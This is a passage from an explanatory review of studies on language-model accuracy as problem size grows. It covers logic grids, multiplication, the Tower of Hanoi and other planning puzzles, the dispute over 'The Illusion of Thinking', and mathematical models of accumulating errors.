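How a model learns is a separate question from what it has learned, however. With enough data, the models became almost perfect on new problems of the same kind. Thomm and colleagues also trained models to follow a chain of matching words through a list. Models that had learned the full task then learned its parts faster than untrained models did. The researchers therefore speculate that the final solution may be built from parts to some extent, even though the models did not learn it that way. They counted a task as learned only when accuracy was almost perfect, so their test could not detect a noisy algorithm.

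### A thousand logic grids

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested many more models on logic grids. It has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes. A program generates a full list of true clues for each puzzle, then removes clues at random as long as the solution remains unique. A model's answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

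The puzzles were grouped by their number of candidate solutions. With N houses, each attribute has N values, which can be arranged in N! orders, so M attributes give (N!)^M candidates. A puzzle with three houses and four attributes has 6⁴ = 1,296 candidates, and one with six houses and six attributes has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

| Model | Under 10³ candidates | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or more |
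|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two reasoning models, o1 and R1, stayed accurate on much larger puzzles than the others, but their accuracy also fell as the puzzles grew. The comparison slightly favors o1 because Lin and colleagues ran it three times and kept the best result.

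In another experiment, the researchers drew 128 answers to each puzzle from GPT-4o. On puzzles with 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ candidates, at least one answer was right 49% of the time, far more than blind guessing could achieve. But when the researchers chose the answer whose entries were most common across the 128 attempts, accuracy was only 7.5%. So on at least 41% of these puzzles, GPT-4o found the solution at least once, yet some wrong entry came up at least as often as the right one. If the errors were rare, random slips, the right entry would be the most common one in every cell, so GPT-4o must often have made the same mistake on the same puzzle.

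### Candidate solutions or solver conflicts?

Lin and colleagues also measured difficulty with Z3, a program that solves logic problems by trying an assignment, working out what follows from it and backtracking when it reaches a contradiction, which counts as a conflict. They ran Z3 on every puzzle 32 times and averaged the number of conflicts. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by straightforward deduction, while one with many requires a lot of backtracking.

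The measure that best predicts a model's errors may not show what procedure the model uses. *QuestBench* (2025), a test of whether models ask for missing information, treats correlations between accuracy and the amount of work different search methods require as a "high-level signal" of the mechanism. By that reasoning, if errors on logic grids rose with the number of conflicts rather than the number of candidates, this would suggest that models solve the grids by trial and backtracking.

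But Lin and colleagues did not test which measure predicts errors better. In their results, accuracy falls as either measure rises, and most models struggle above about 10⁷ candidates or 20 conflicts. Both measures also rise as the grid grows, so a fair test would compare puzzles of the same size that cause Z3 different numbers of conflicts.

The number of candidates is a poor guide to the procedure a model used. R1 solved more than a quarter of the puzzles with at least 10¹⁰ candidates, which is too many for any model to write out and check. Errors can rise with this number because larger grids have more cells to fill. On the logarithmic scale that Lin and colleagues use in their graphs, the number of candidates grows in direct proportion to the number of attributes, so a model that filled the cells one at a time, with occasional slips, would also make more mistakes as the number of candidates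 rose.

Most of the evidence that conflicts matter comes from the length of models' reasoning. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview, an early version of o1, used about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, the length levelled off. *SMTrap* (2026), a paper on puzzles that drive up the cost of running reasoning models, found that conflicts tracked output length better than two other counts from Z3, trial assignments and automatic deductions. These results fit a model that backtracks when it meets contradictions. But longer reasoning doesn't necessarily mean more errors, and a model may also write more because the puzzle itself is longer.

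A more controlled experiment found no link between conflicts and errors. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, asked three language models whether logical formulas could be true. He compared two families of formulas with almost the same density of clauses, one of which caused a solver up to 51 times as many conflicts as the other. If models shared the solver's difficulties, they should have done better on the family with fewer conflicts. Two models did, by 20 and 17 percentage points, but the third did worse by 32. Across all the formulas that could not be true, the models were right slightly more often when the solver met more conflicts.

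Verma also renamed the variables in some formulas and reordered their parts, which leaves the logic unchanged. This lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy by 93 points on average. An algorithm that works on the logical structure would not be so sensitive to names and order. However, these were bare formulas rather than logic grids, and Llama 4 showed no similar drop.

Similar effects appear in logic grids. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) adds five irrelevant clues to each puzzle, which leaves the number of candidate solutions unchanged. On grids of four houses and five attributes, this lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by 15 ± 7 percentage points. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) reports that models solved puzzles more often when the solutions matched social stereotypes than when they contradicted them. An elimination algorithm would treat both kinds alike.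 A model could still be following such an algorithm and make more errors when the correct entry is unexpected, but then its per-step error rate would depend on the content and not just on the number of steps.

### How far have the limits moved?

GPT-4 got 4% of 4-digit multiplications right in 2023. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models stayed above 50% accuracy on factors of up to 8 digits, while smaller models' accuracy dropped sharply at 4 digits. All of the models failed at 15 digits.

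Much of the improvement depends on the chain of thought. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares models at different reasoning settings and counts an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits are right.

| Model | Multiplication with little or no reasoning | With maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% |
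| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |

These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 59%, because Dziri and colleagues used different problems. But GPT-5's two scores are very far apart. The 97.8% measures what it does across written steps, while the 14.2% is closer to measuring what it can do within a few forward passes.

Models now score close to the maximum on Lin and colleagues' logic grid puzzles. A reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL ranks first on LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* leaderboard, which gathers scores from elsewhere, with 97.3%. Lin and colleagues reported a best overall score of 81.0%, by o1. If the new score also counts only puzzles solved completely, Qwen3-VL failed on 27 of the 1,000. Even if all 27 were among the 200 largest, it solved at least 86% of that group, compared with 42.5% for o1. The steep decline that Lin and colleagues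 called a "curse of complexity" has thus largely disappeared over the range of sizes they tested, at least for the strongest models.

In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters on the same puzzles. The version trained to follow instructions solved 98% of the smallest puzzles, 86% and 48% of the two middle groups, and 6% of the largest. It did far better than Llama 3.1 405B, a model about a hundred times its size, but its accuracy fell just as clearly with puzzle size.

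The version trained to reason at length did much worse, scoring 79%, 8%, 0% and 0%. The likely cause is the 4,096-token limit that Skaisgiris and colleagues set on each answer. On these puzzles, o1-preview used an average of about 5,300 hidden tokens. A model that reaches the limit before answering scores zero, whatever procedure it was following.

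## What does the collapse of accuracy on planning puzzles show?

The best-known dispute about accuracy and problem size also involved a limit on answer length. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. They concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". Critics replied that the models had run out of room for their answers, or that some of the puzzles had no solution.

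### Four puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks, stacked on the first peg in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. To do this, the solver moves the top N − 1 disks to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the other N − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

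In checker jumping, N red checkers stand to the left of an empty space and N blue ones to the right, and the two groups have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump over one checker of the other colour, but it cannot move back. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.

In river crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that can't travel empty. An actor may not be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people in puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people in larger ones. In blocks world, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order by moving one top block at a time.

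Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. Any legal sequence that reached the goal counted as correct, even if it was longer than necessary.

The results fall into three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero, however many tokens they could use. The size at which the reasoning models collapsed differed greatly between puzzles.

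| Puzzle | Where reasoning models collapse | Shortest solution at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | from 7 or 8 disks | 127 or 255 moves |
| Checker jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 moves |
| River crossing | 3 pairs | 11 crossings |

Blocks world had less of a cliff. R1 solved 44.1% of puzzles with 4 blocks, but none with 30.

### The first wrong move

The simulator also showed where each answer went wrong. With ten disks, the first error typically came around move 100, a tenth of the way through. With eight disks, it came around move 40 or 50 of 255. In river crossing with three pairs, it came as early as the fourth crossing.

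Models sometimes made their first error earlier in larger puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but failed before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues consider this inconsistent with a model that applies one procedure at every size.

This point is stronger than it looks, because the ten-disk and twelve-disk puzzles begin with the same moves. To move twelve disks to the third peg, we first move eleven to the middle peg, and to do that we first move ten to the third peg. The shortest solution for twelve disks therefore starts with all 1,023 moves of the solution for ten. If Claude was following the standard procedure, it got moves wrong in one puzzle that it got right in the other.

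A noisy algorithm could still do this if its per-step error rate rises with the number of disks, perhaps because there are more disks to track. The comparison is also weak if it rests on a few runs. With a 1% chance of error at each move, 39% of runs would fail within the first 50 moves, whatever the number of disks.

### Less reasoning on harder puzzles

Like a model's error rate, the length of its written reasoning can be compared across puzzle sizes. If a model worked through the Tower of Hanoi move by move before answering, its reasoning should roughly double in length with each added disk. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning got longer at first, then shortened near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly far below their token limits. The drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

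Random slips don't explain the drop, since a model that makes more mistakes still has to write out the steps. The drop suggests that the models change strategy as puzzles grow. The children Siegler studied also mixed strategies, and a single curve through their averages hid the change.

Reasoning length measures only the text before the answer. A model can reason briefly and then work out the moves as it writes the final list, since each move can depend on the ones before it. Short reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped following a procedure.

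On small puzzles, length is a poor count of steps because Claude tended to keep writing after it had found a correct solution. In one example with two disks, it found the three-move solution at once and then went over it six more times. Shojaee and colleagues extracted every complete solution that Claude proposed in its reasoning. On easy puzzles, correct solutions tended to come early, followed by wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the correct ones came late. With eight or more disks, almost none were correct.

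### Following a given algorithm

A model might fail because it can't find a solution method. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode for solving the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They found this surprising, because following a method should take much less work than inventing one.

The result shows that not knowing the method wasn't the main problem. It is only weak evidence about whether the models were following the method, because a model that already knew the algorithm and made occasional slips would also gain nothing from reading it again. Raju and Netrapalli later gave models a rule that directly identifies the disk for each move. The rule is to write the move's number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, whose last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest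 disk moves. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed when they asked for many moves, as it would if small errors accumulated.

Critics suggested that the pseudocode made no difference only because the Hanoi algorithm is so well known. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with checker jumping, and again saw no meaningful improvement. But the pseudocode for this puzzle searches by trial and error. It slides a red checker into the gap, slides a second one after it, reaches a dead end and backs up. Running it takes far more steps than the 24 moves in the solution for four checkers of each colour, so this test doesn't show that models fail when they only have to carry out prescribed steps.

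Worked examples are another way to supply a method. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave two leading language models of the time worked examples of blocks-world problems. The examples helped substantially only when they were very similar to the problem, and the benefit faded as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. Dziri and colleagues had found a similar limit when they finetuned GPT-3 on worked multiplications. In both cases the models seem to have learned something that depended on the problem sizes they were shown.

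Shojaee and colleagues infer from these findings that the models' success depends on solutions learned in training. They reason that a general procedure should work at every size, benefit from explicit instructions and use more steps on longer problems. The models did none of these things beyond a certain point. The objections challenge the first finding, that the models could not solve the larger puzzles.

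### Did the models run out of space?

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argues that long answers exceed the models' output limits. At about 10 tokens per Tower of Hanoi move, a twelve-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a thirteen-disk solution needs about 82,000. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens, so they could not write out all the moves for thirteen disks.

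This cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, where the full list takes only about 2,600 tokens. In an earlier version of the Comment, Lawsen put the limit at seven or eight disks because he assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step. He dropped this assumption after readers pointed out that models don't do that.

Lawsen now argues that models choose to stop early. In one replication posted on Twitter, a model broke off a Tower of Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". On this view, scoring such an answer as incorrect in a simulator wrongly treats an unfinished list of moves as a failure to reason.

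Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end. This is a good reply, because the moves in a list that a model cuts short would still be correct, whereas these lists contained illegal moves. They also removed puzzles with more than twelve disks from the revised paper. The reply does not rule out a subtler effect, in which a model reasons less carefully before starting a long answer.

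Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, giving it the resulting position before each new request. In ten trials per size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of a single answer is not the whole explanation. But the full solution still requires the same number of correct moves, so errors could accumulate as before.

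The amount of reasoning per request also dropped on the largest puzzles, although each request asked for only a few moves. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they kept writing at length but did worse, and had problems on puzzles with four or more disks. In most trials they broke no rules but moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

Another objection is that sampling may cause the collapse. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues reran R1 with the randomness switched off, so that it always wrote its highest-scoring token. It solved no puzzles with eight disks, compared with 18.2% before. Random token choice therefore does not cause the collapse, though a network can also make mistakes in its forward passes without sampling.

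### One disk at a time

A model that writes a long list of moves has to keep track of where every disk is. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. They let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move one disk at a time through a software tool, which blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each move. The models could also see all their earlier moves.

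Accuracy collapsed on smaller puzzles than when the same models wrote the whole solution at once. The models got stuck in loops, returning to positions they had already visited. With eight disks, about 40% of continuations from a revisited position repeated ones the model had already tried there.

Since the tool kept track of the disks, these were failures to choose the right move from at most three legal ones. Random slips would not produce such loops either, because a model that usually chose correctly would probably do so when it came back to the same position. Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with perfect play and with random play, and found that the choices differed more from both as disks were added.

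This is some of the best evidence that a model was not running the Hanoi algorithm, even noisily, but it applies only to the setting in which the researchers found it. They ran each test once, on the two models they had used as the non-reasoning versions in their single-answer tests. The long record of past moves may also have encouraged repetition. Su and colleagues suggest that models do better on a single answer because they can recall whole solutions from training, but they did not test this.

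### Impossible crossings

Lawsen's most damaging objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With a three-person boat, six or more pairs cannot all get across. The original study included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure.

Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from the revised paper. They point out that their models mostly collapsed at three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips. The finding therefore still holds for those models, but other models don't collapse at three pairs. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, it had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-person boat. It also reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It struggled most with four and five pairs and a three-person boat.

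This comparison is useful because it varies the number of moves while keeping the puzzle and the model the same. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Every actor stays with their agent, so this pattern always follows the rules, and repeating it takes 100 pairs across in 197 trips. The puzzle with five pairs needs far fewer trips, but most boatloads break the rules or make no progress. Gemini's errors rose with the difficulty of choosing the next crossing, not with the number of crossings.

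### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen calls the test preliminary and says in a footnote that it had too few trials for a firm result. The Comment is therefore useful as a list of possible flaws, but it gives only weak evidence of what models can do.

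Even with more trials, this test could not show how models produce their moves. The programs for 3 disks and 15 disks differ by only one number, so the task does not get harder as disks are added. Writing the program shows that a model can state the algorithm, but not that it follows the algorithm when it writes out moves. The tests with pseudocode also suggest that stating the algorithm was never the obstacle.

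Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program probably occurs in the training data, and that letting a computer carry out the steps would defeat the purpose of the test. They compare this to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. Their reply is reasonable if the question is whether the model itself carries out the steps, but less so if it is whether the model understands the puzzle.

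### Is the number of moves the right cost?

The last objection is that the minimum number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A Tower of Hanoi solution is long, but a solver can choose each move by a simple rule, without looking ahead. On every other move, the smallest disk goes one peg further in the same direction, wrapping around at the end. On the moves in between, only one legal move leaves the smallest disk where it is.

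The other puzzles do require looking ahead. In checker jumping, a legal move can make the puzzle unsolvable because checkers can't move backward, whereas in Hanoi every legal move can be undone, and the simulator accepted detours. In river crossing, each trip requires checking everyone on both banks and in the boat.

Claude had trouble with that check even in the smallest river crossing. In one example with two pairs, it rejected several safe positions as violations of the rules, then accepted a solution that left one actor with the other's agent. The prompt had included a correct solution for two pairs to show the answer format, so copying it would have been enough.

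Lawsen adds that the blocks-world prompt included an instruction to find the shortest solution, which is much harder than finding any solution, although the simulator also accepted longer ones. The revised paper omits this instruction from the prompt.

Shojaee and colleagues agree that their measure is meant for comparing sizes within a puzzle, but they doubt that the need to search explains the differences between puzzles, because the small river crossings leave little to search. The number of possible arrangements in each puzzle supports their doubt. Three pairs and a boat can be arranged in at most 128 ways, many of them against the rules. Four checkers of each colour can be arranged in 630 ways, and eight Hanoi disks in 6,561. The models did best on Hanoi, which has the most positions and the longest solution of the three.

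"The Illusion of Thinking" attributes the failures on larger river crossings to their rarity on the web, which means models have seen few solutions. But the version with three pairs and a two-person boat is the old jealous husbands puzzle, with actors and agents in place of the couples. Its solution is therefore not rare, though the new names may make the puzzle harder to recognise. Rarity also doesn't easily explain Gemini's success on 100 pairs, a version that must be rarer still.

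If a model makes 100 correct Hanoi moves but fails on the fourth trip of an 11-trip river crossing, no single per-move error rate can explain both results. This counts against the idea that models solve all planning problems with one general procedure and occasional slips. It does not show that they have no procedure for Hanoi, because a model could reliably follow a simple rule in one puzzle and have nothing comparable for another, as a person might.

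Comparing the puzzles cannot show which feature affects accuracy, because Hanoi has both an easy rule for the next move and a famous solution, and the other puzzles differ from it in several ways at once. Comparing river crossings with different boats is more useful, since the rules stay the same and only the difficulty of choosing the next trip changes.

### Newer models

Later models get further on these puzzles, but their accuracy still drops as the puzzles get harder. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of six models on nine puzzles, including Hanoi, checker jumping and river crossing. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all problems and Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than 70%. Averaged over models and puzzles, accuracy fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels of difficulty.

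| Puzzle | Results in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All six models solved levels 1 and 2. At level 4, only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 did not collapse. |
| Checker jumping | Several models collapsed at level 2. GPT-5 Pro lasted longest. |
| River crossing | GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview stayed stable, while the others often collapsed from level 2. |

Utsho and colleagues report these results by level rather than by number of disks or pairs, so we can't compare them directly with the collapse points reported in 2025. They also count an answer as a collapse if it is incomplete or the checking program can't read it, so it is again hard to tell unfinished answers from wrong ones.

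They expected accuracy to fall gradually if models reason algorithmically and abruptly if they rely on heuristics, so they took the sharp drops as a sign of heuristics. But their formula for a solver with a fixed chance of error per move also predicts a sharp drop on the Tower of Hanoi, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. An abrupt collapse is therefore weak evidence for either view.

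The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5 Pro did best overall and lasted longest on checker jumping, but it collapsed on Hanoi at a level where DeepSeek V3.2 did not, even though DeepSeek V3.2 was weaker on most of the other puzzles. If each model used one general planning procedure and differed only in how often it made mistakes, the more reliable model should have done better on both checker jumping and Hanoi. More likely, each model has its own mix of methods, which work well on some puzzles and badly on others.

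## Can the shape of the accuracy curve identify the procedure?

A fall in accuracy on larger problems fits both a noisy algorithm and pattern matching. The two might still produce different curves, such as a steady decline from the start or high accuracy followed by a drop. Several researchers have therefore written their explanations as formulas and compared these with measured accuracy.

### Steps that fail independently

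Suppose that an algorithm takes n steps on a problem, that each step goes wrong with probability e whatever happened before, and that a single wrong step spoils the answer. The chance of getting the first step right is 1 − e, the chance of getting the first two right is (1 − e)², and so on, so

accuracy = (1 − e)^n

If each step fails independently with probability e, a model's accuracy on an n-step problem is (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.01, accuracy is 90.4% at 10 steps and 36.6% at 100. Doubling the number of steps squares the accuracy, so a model that solves 80% of 50-step problems should solve 64% of 100-step problems. If it solves only 30%, the formula is wrong for that model.

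Dziri and colleagues prove two results of this kind. In the first, an algorithm applies the same operation to n separate inputs and then combines the results. Long multiplication does this when it multiplies one factor by each digit of the other and adds the rows. Let d be the highest chance that wrong rows still add up to the right answer. If each row is wrong independently with probability e and the adding is perfect, then

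chance of a wrong answer ≥ (1 − d) × (1 − (1 − e)^n)

With three rows, a 5% error rate per row and d = 0, about 14% of answers are wrong.

In the second result, the algorithm applies an operation to its own output again and again. An early mistake then makes every later input wrong, unless another mistake happens to cancel it. Let m be the highest chance that a step turns a wrong value back into the right one, and let a(n) be the chance that the value is right after n steps. The value can be right because it was right before and the new step worked, or because it was wrong before and the new step repaired it:

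a(n) ≤ (1 − e) × a(n − 1) + m × (1 − a(n − 1))

Starting from a(1) = 1 − e, this gives

a(n) ≤ m/(m + e) + (1 − e − m)^(n − 1) × (1 − e − m/(m + e))

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows. With e = 0.01 and m = 0.001, accuracy is at most 39% after 100 steps, and this bound falls towards 9% with more steps. The paper's informal statement omits the first term, m/(m + e), from the bound but gives the correct limit.

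Dziri and colleagues assume that m is much smaller than e. This assumption is reasonable for a model that writes each step only once, but reasoning models can go back and check their work. If each step had a 50% chance of correcting an earlier mistake, accuracy would level off at 98%.

Both results describe a system that runs the algorithm with occasional slips, so they can't show that a model has no algorithm. Dziri and colleagues note that the results apply to any accurate estimator of such tasks, not just to transformers, the type of network behind these language models. The results also don't establish the problem size at which accuracy collapses. With an error rate of 1% per step and no recovery, half of the answers are wrong after 69 steps, but with an error rate of 0.01%, reaching that point takes about 6,900 steps.

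### The same curve from pattern matching

Pattern matching can produce exactly the same numbers. As an illustration, suppose that someone writes messages by picking code words at random from a codebook of 10,000, and that a model has memorised the meanings of 9,900 of them. It never misremembers a word, but it can't work out one that it hasn't seen, so it decodes a message only if it knows every word. If p is the share of words it knows and n is the number of words in the message, then

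accuracy = p^n

If a model decodes each word correctly with probability p = 0.99, it decodes 90.4% of 10-word messages and 36.6% of 100-word messages. An algorithm that takes one step per word, with an error rate of e = 1% per step, has the same accuracy. More data on accuracy and length won't distinguish the two, because their formulas for n words, pⁿ and (1 − e)ⁿ, are identical when p = 1 − e.

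A model with random slips and a model with an incomplete codebook differ in which problems they get wrong. If a model with random slips solves half of 1,000 equally hard problems and then tries them all again, it will get about 250 right both times, 250 wrong both times and 500 right only once. A model with an incomplete codebook will get the same 500 right and the same 500 wrong each time. In general, if attempts at a problem are independent, the share of problems that a model solves on both attempts is a² + V, where a is its average accuracy and V is the variance of its success rate across problems. V is zero if every problem is equally hard for the model, and a(1 − a) if the model always gets the same result on a given problem.

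For a fair test, the problems must match in both length and the amount of work they take. Additions of equal length differ, for example, in how many columns sum to 9 or 10, where an error of one changes the carry, so random slips might affect some additions more often than others.

Lin and colleagues came close to running this test when they drew 128 answers to each logic grid from GPT-4o. The model failed some puzzles repeatedly, which is evidence against the idea that its errors are rare random slips. It also occasionally solved those same puzzles, so it doesn't seem to either always solve a given puzzle or never solve it.

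### Errors that build up to a threshold

The formula (1 − e)^n treats each step as either right or wrong. But the vector from which a network picks a token can be slightly off without changing the token, as long as the right token is still the closest match. Raju and Netrapalli propose that small errors in attention accumulate over a long text until they are large enough to change a token.

Their formula applies to tasks with one correct answer, made up of a few kinds of token, such as digits. An algorithm must be able to solve the task by repeating a simple step that uses only a few tokens at a time. They make four assumptions:

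1. For a given prompt, the language model behaves like a small transformer whose weights differ slightly from those of one that solves the task perfectly.
2. It writes a wrong token if its output vector differs from the perfect one by more than a threshold τ, and only then.
3. The largest such difference in an answer has q components. Across problems, each component follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v.
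4. The variance grows with the length of the task, c, as v = σ²c^(2α).

An answer is correct if its largest error stays below the threshold. Accuracy is therefore the probability that the squares of q normal variables add up to less than τ², which is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2), where r = qσ²/τ²

Here γ(s, x) is the integral of t^(s − 1) × exp(−t) from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity.

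The average squared error is rc^(2α) times the squared threshold, so r measures the noise per token. q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The exponent α describes how errors from different tokens combine. It is 1/2 if the errors are unrelated and partly cancel, and 1 if they are all in the same direction. Raju and Netrapalli set α to 1, which leaves r and q to fit for each model and prompt.

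For q = 2 and α = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Unlike (1 − e)^n, this curve is almost flat for short tasks.

On very long tasks, the second argument of γ, x = q/(2rc^(2α)), is close to zero, so exp(−t) is close to 1 throughout the integral and γ(s, x) is about x^s/s. With s = q/2, accuracy is proportional to (c^(−2α))^(q/2), or c^(−αq). The main text of the paper gives c^(−2αq), but the expansion in its appendix agrees with c^(−αq). The example with q = 2 also agrees with c^(−αq), under which accuracy should fall by a factor of about 4 each time the length doubles. Accuracy falls from 22.1% at length 200 to 6.1% at 400 and 1.6% at 800, whereas the exponent in the main text would require a factor of 16.

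### Eight tasks and three models

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 different prompts, usually 200 for each model and length. The table shows the length at which rc² = 1 in each fit, meaning that the average squared error equals the squared threshold. The formula gives an accuracy between 55% and 73% at that length, depending on q.

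| Task, and what the length counts | Does the prompt lay out the steps? | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list (items) | No | 61 | 66 | 141 |
| Repeatedly multiplying and adding (rounds) | Yes | 102 | 45 | 132 |
| Choosing numbers that aren't neighbours (items) | Yes | 88 | 51 | 82 |
| Tower of Hanoi (moves) | Yes | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Plain addition (digits) | No | 16 | 16 | Formula fails |
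| Addition by a fixed method (digits) | Yes | 24 | 32 | 21 |
| Binary addition (digits) | No | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Multiplying by 7,869 (digits of the other factor) | Yes | 7 | 8 | 11 |

In the Tower of Hanoi test by Shojaee and colleagues, a longer solution also meant more disks. Raju and Netrapalli always used ten disks and asked for the first c moves, so only the length of the answer changed. Accuracy collapsed even though the prompt supplied the rule for each move. They attribute the collapse to an accumulation of small errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

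The collapse shows that a long answer can be enough to cause failure. The good fit is less informative. An answer counts as correct only if all c moves are right, so accuracy is roughly the chance that the first mistake comes after move c. That chance falls as c grows for any procedure that sometimes goes wrong, whether or not the model is following the rule in the prompt.

### Gemini's additions

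The formula failed completely only for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, a task where it did describe the accuracy of Flash and R1. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that their first assumption is wrong here. If Pro adds short numbers by one method and long numbers by another, no single small network with fixed weights can represent Pro at every length.

They tested this by telling the model which method to use. To combine 123 and 4,567, the model had to reverse the digits to get 3, 2, 1 and 7, 6, 5, 4, then pair them up, filling in a zero for the shorter number. The pairs add up to 10, 8, 6 and 4. Carrying the 1 gives 0, 9, 6 and 4, and reversing those gives 4,690. The prompt avoided the word "addition" to discourage the model from using a method it had already learned. With these instructions, Pro's accuracy followed the formula.

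This is the most informative result in the study because it shows that the formula can fail, which makes a good fit informative, and that changing the procedure can remove the failure. But the new prompt also made the model write every digit separately and write down all its intermediate results, which might have made its errors more regular even if it had used a single method all along. The fitted value of q is also only 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of competing tokens.

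Raju and Netrapalli inferred from Pro's accuracy that it changed methods, but accuracy alone isn't enough to identify the methods or where Pro switched between them. The smooth curves of Flash and R1 don't show that each model used a single method, because a model that gradually shifts from one method to another can also have a smooth curve. Similarly, children's addition times formed a straight line even though the children used a mix of strategies.

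### What a good fit leaves open

The formula fits many other cases, but five of the eight prompts laid out the steps. Those tests show that models given an algorithm produce this kind of curve. To infer from the curve that a model was running an algorithm with small errors, we also need to know whether models without one would produce it.

A pattern matcher could in principle produce the same accuracy curve. Suppose it answers correctly whenever a problem is close enough to something in its training data. We could describe the mismatch by q numbers, each normally distributed across problems, with a spread that grows in proportion to length. The last three assumptions would then hold for the mismatch instead of the error, and the formula for accuracy would be the same.

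Asking the same question repeatedly may not distinguish these cases. In Raju and Netrapalli's theory, the input fully determines the output vector and random token choice plays no role, so a problem that produces too large an error would fail every time, as would a message with an unknown code word. Real reasoning models write a different chain of thought on each attempt, so their errors may vary more than the theory implies. Raju and Netrapalli used a new problem for each prompt, so their data can't show how often a model fails twice on the same problem.

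We also can't use the formula to identify which algorithm a model runs. The formula depends on the algorithm only through c, and multiplying c by a constant changes r but not the shape of the curve, so every algorithm whose work grows in proportion to problem length will fit equally well. Raju and Netrapalli acknowledge that several networks could solve a task perfectly, and leave the choice between them to later work.

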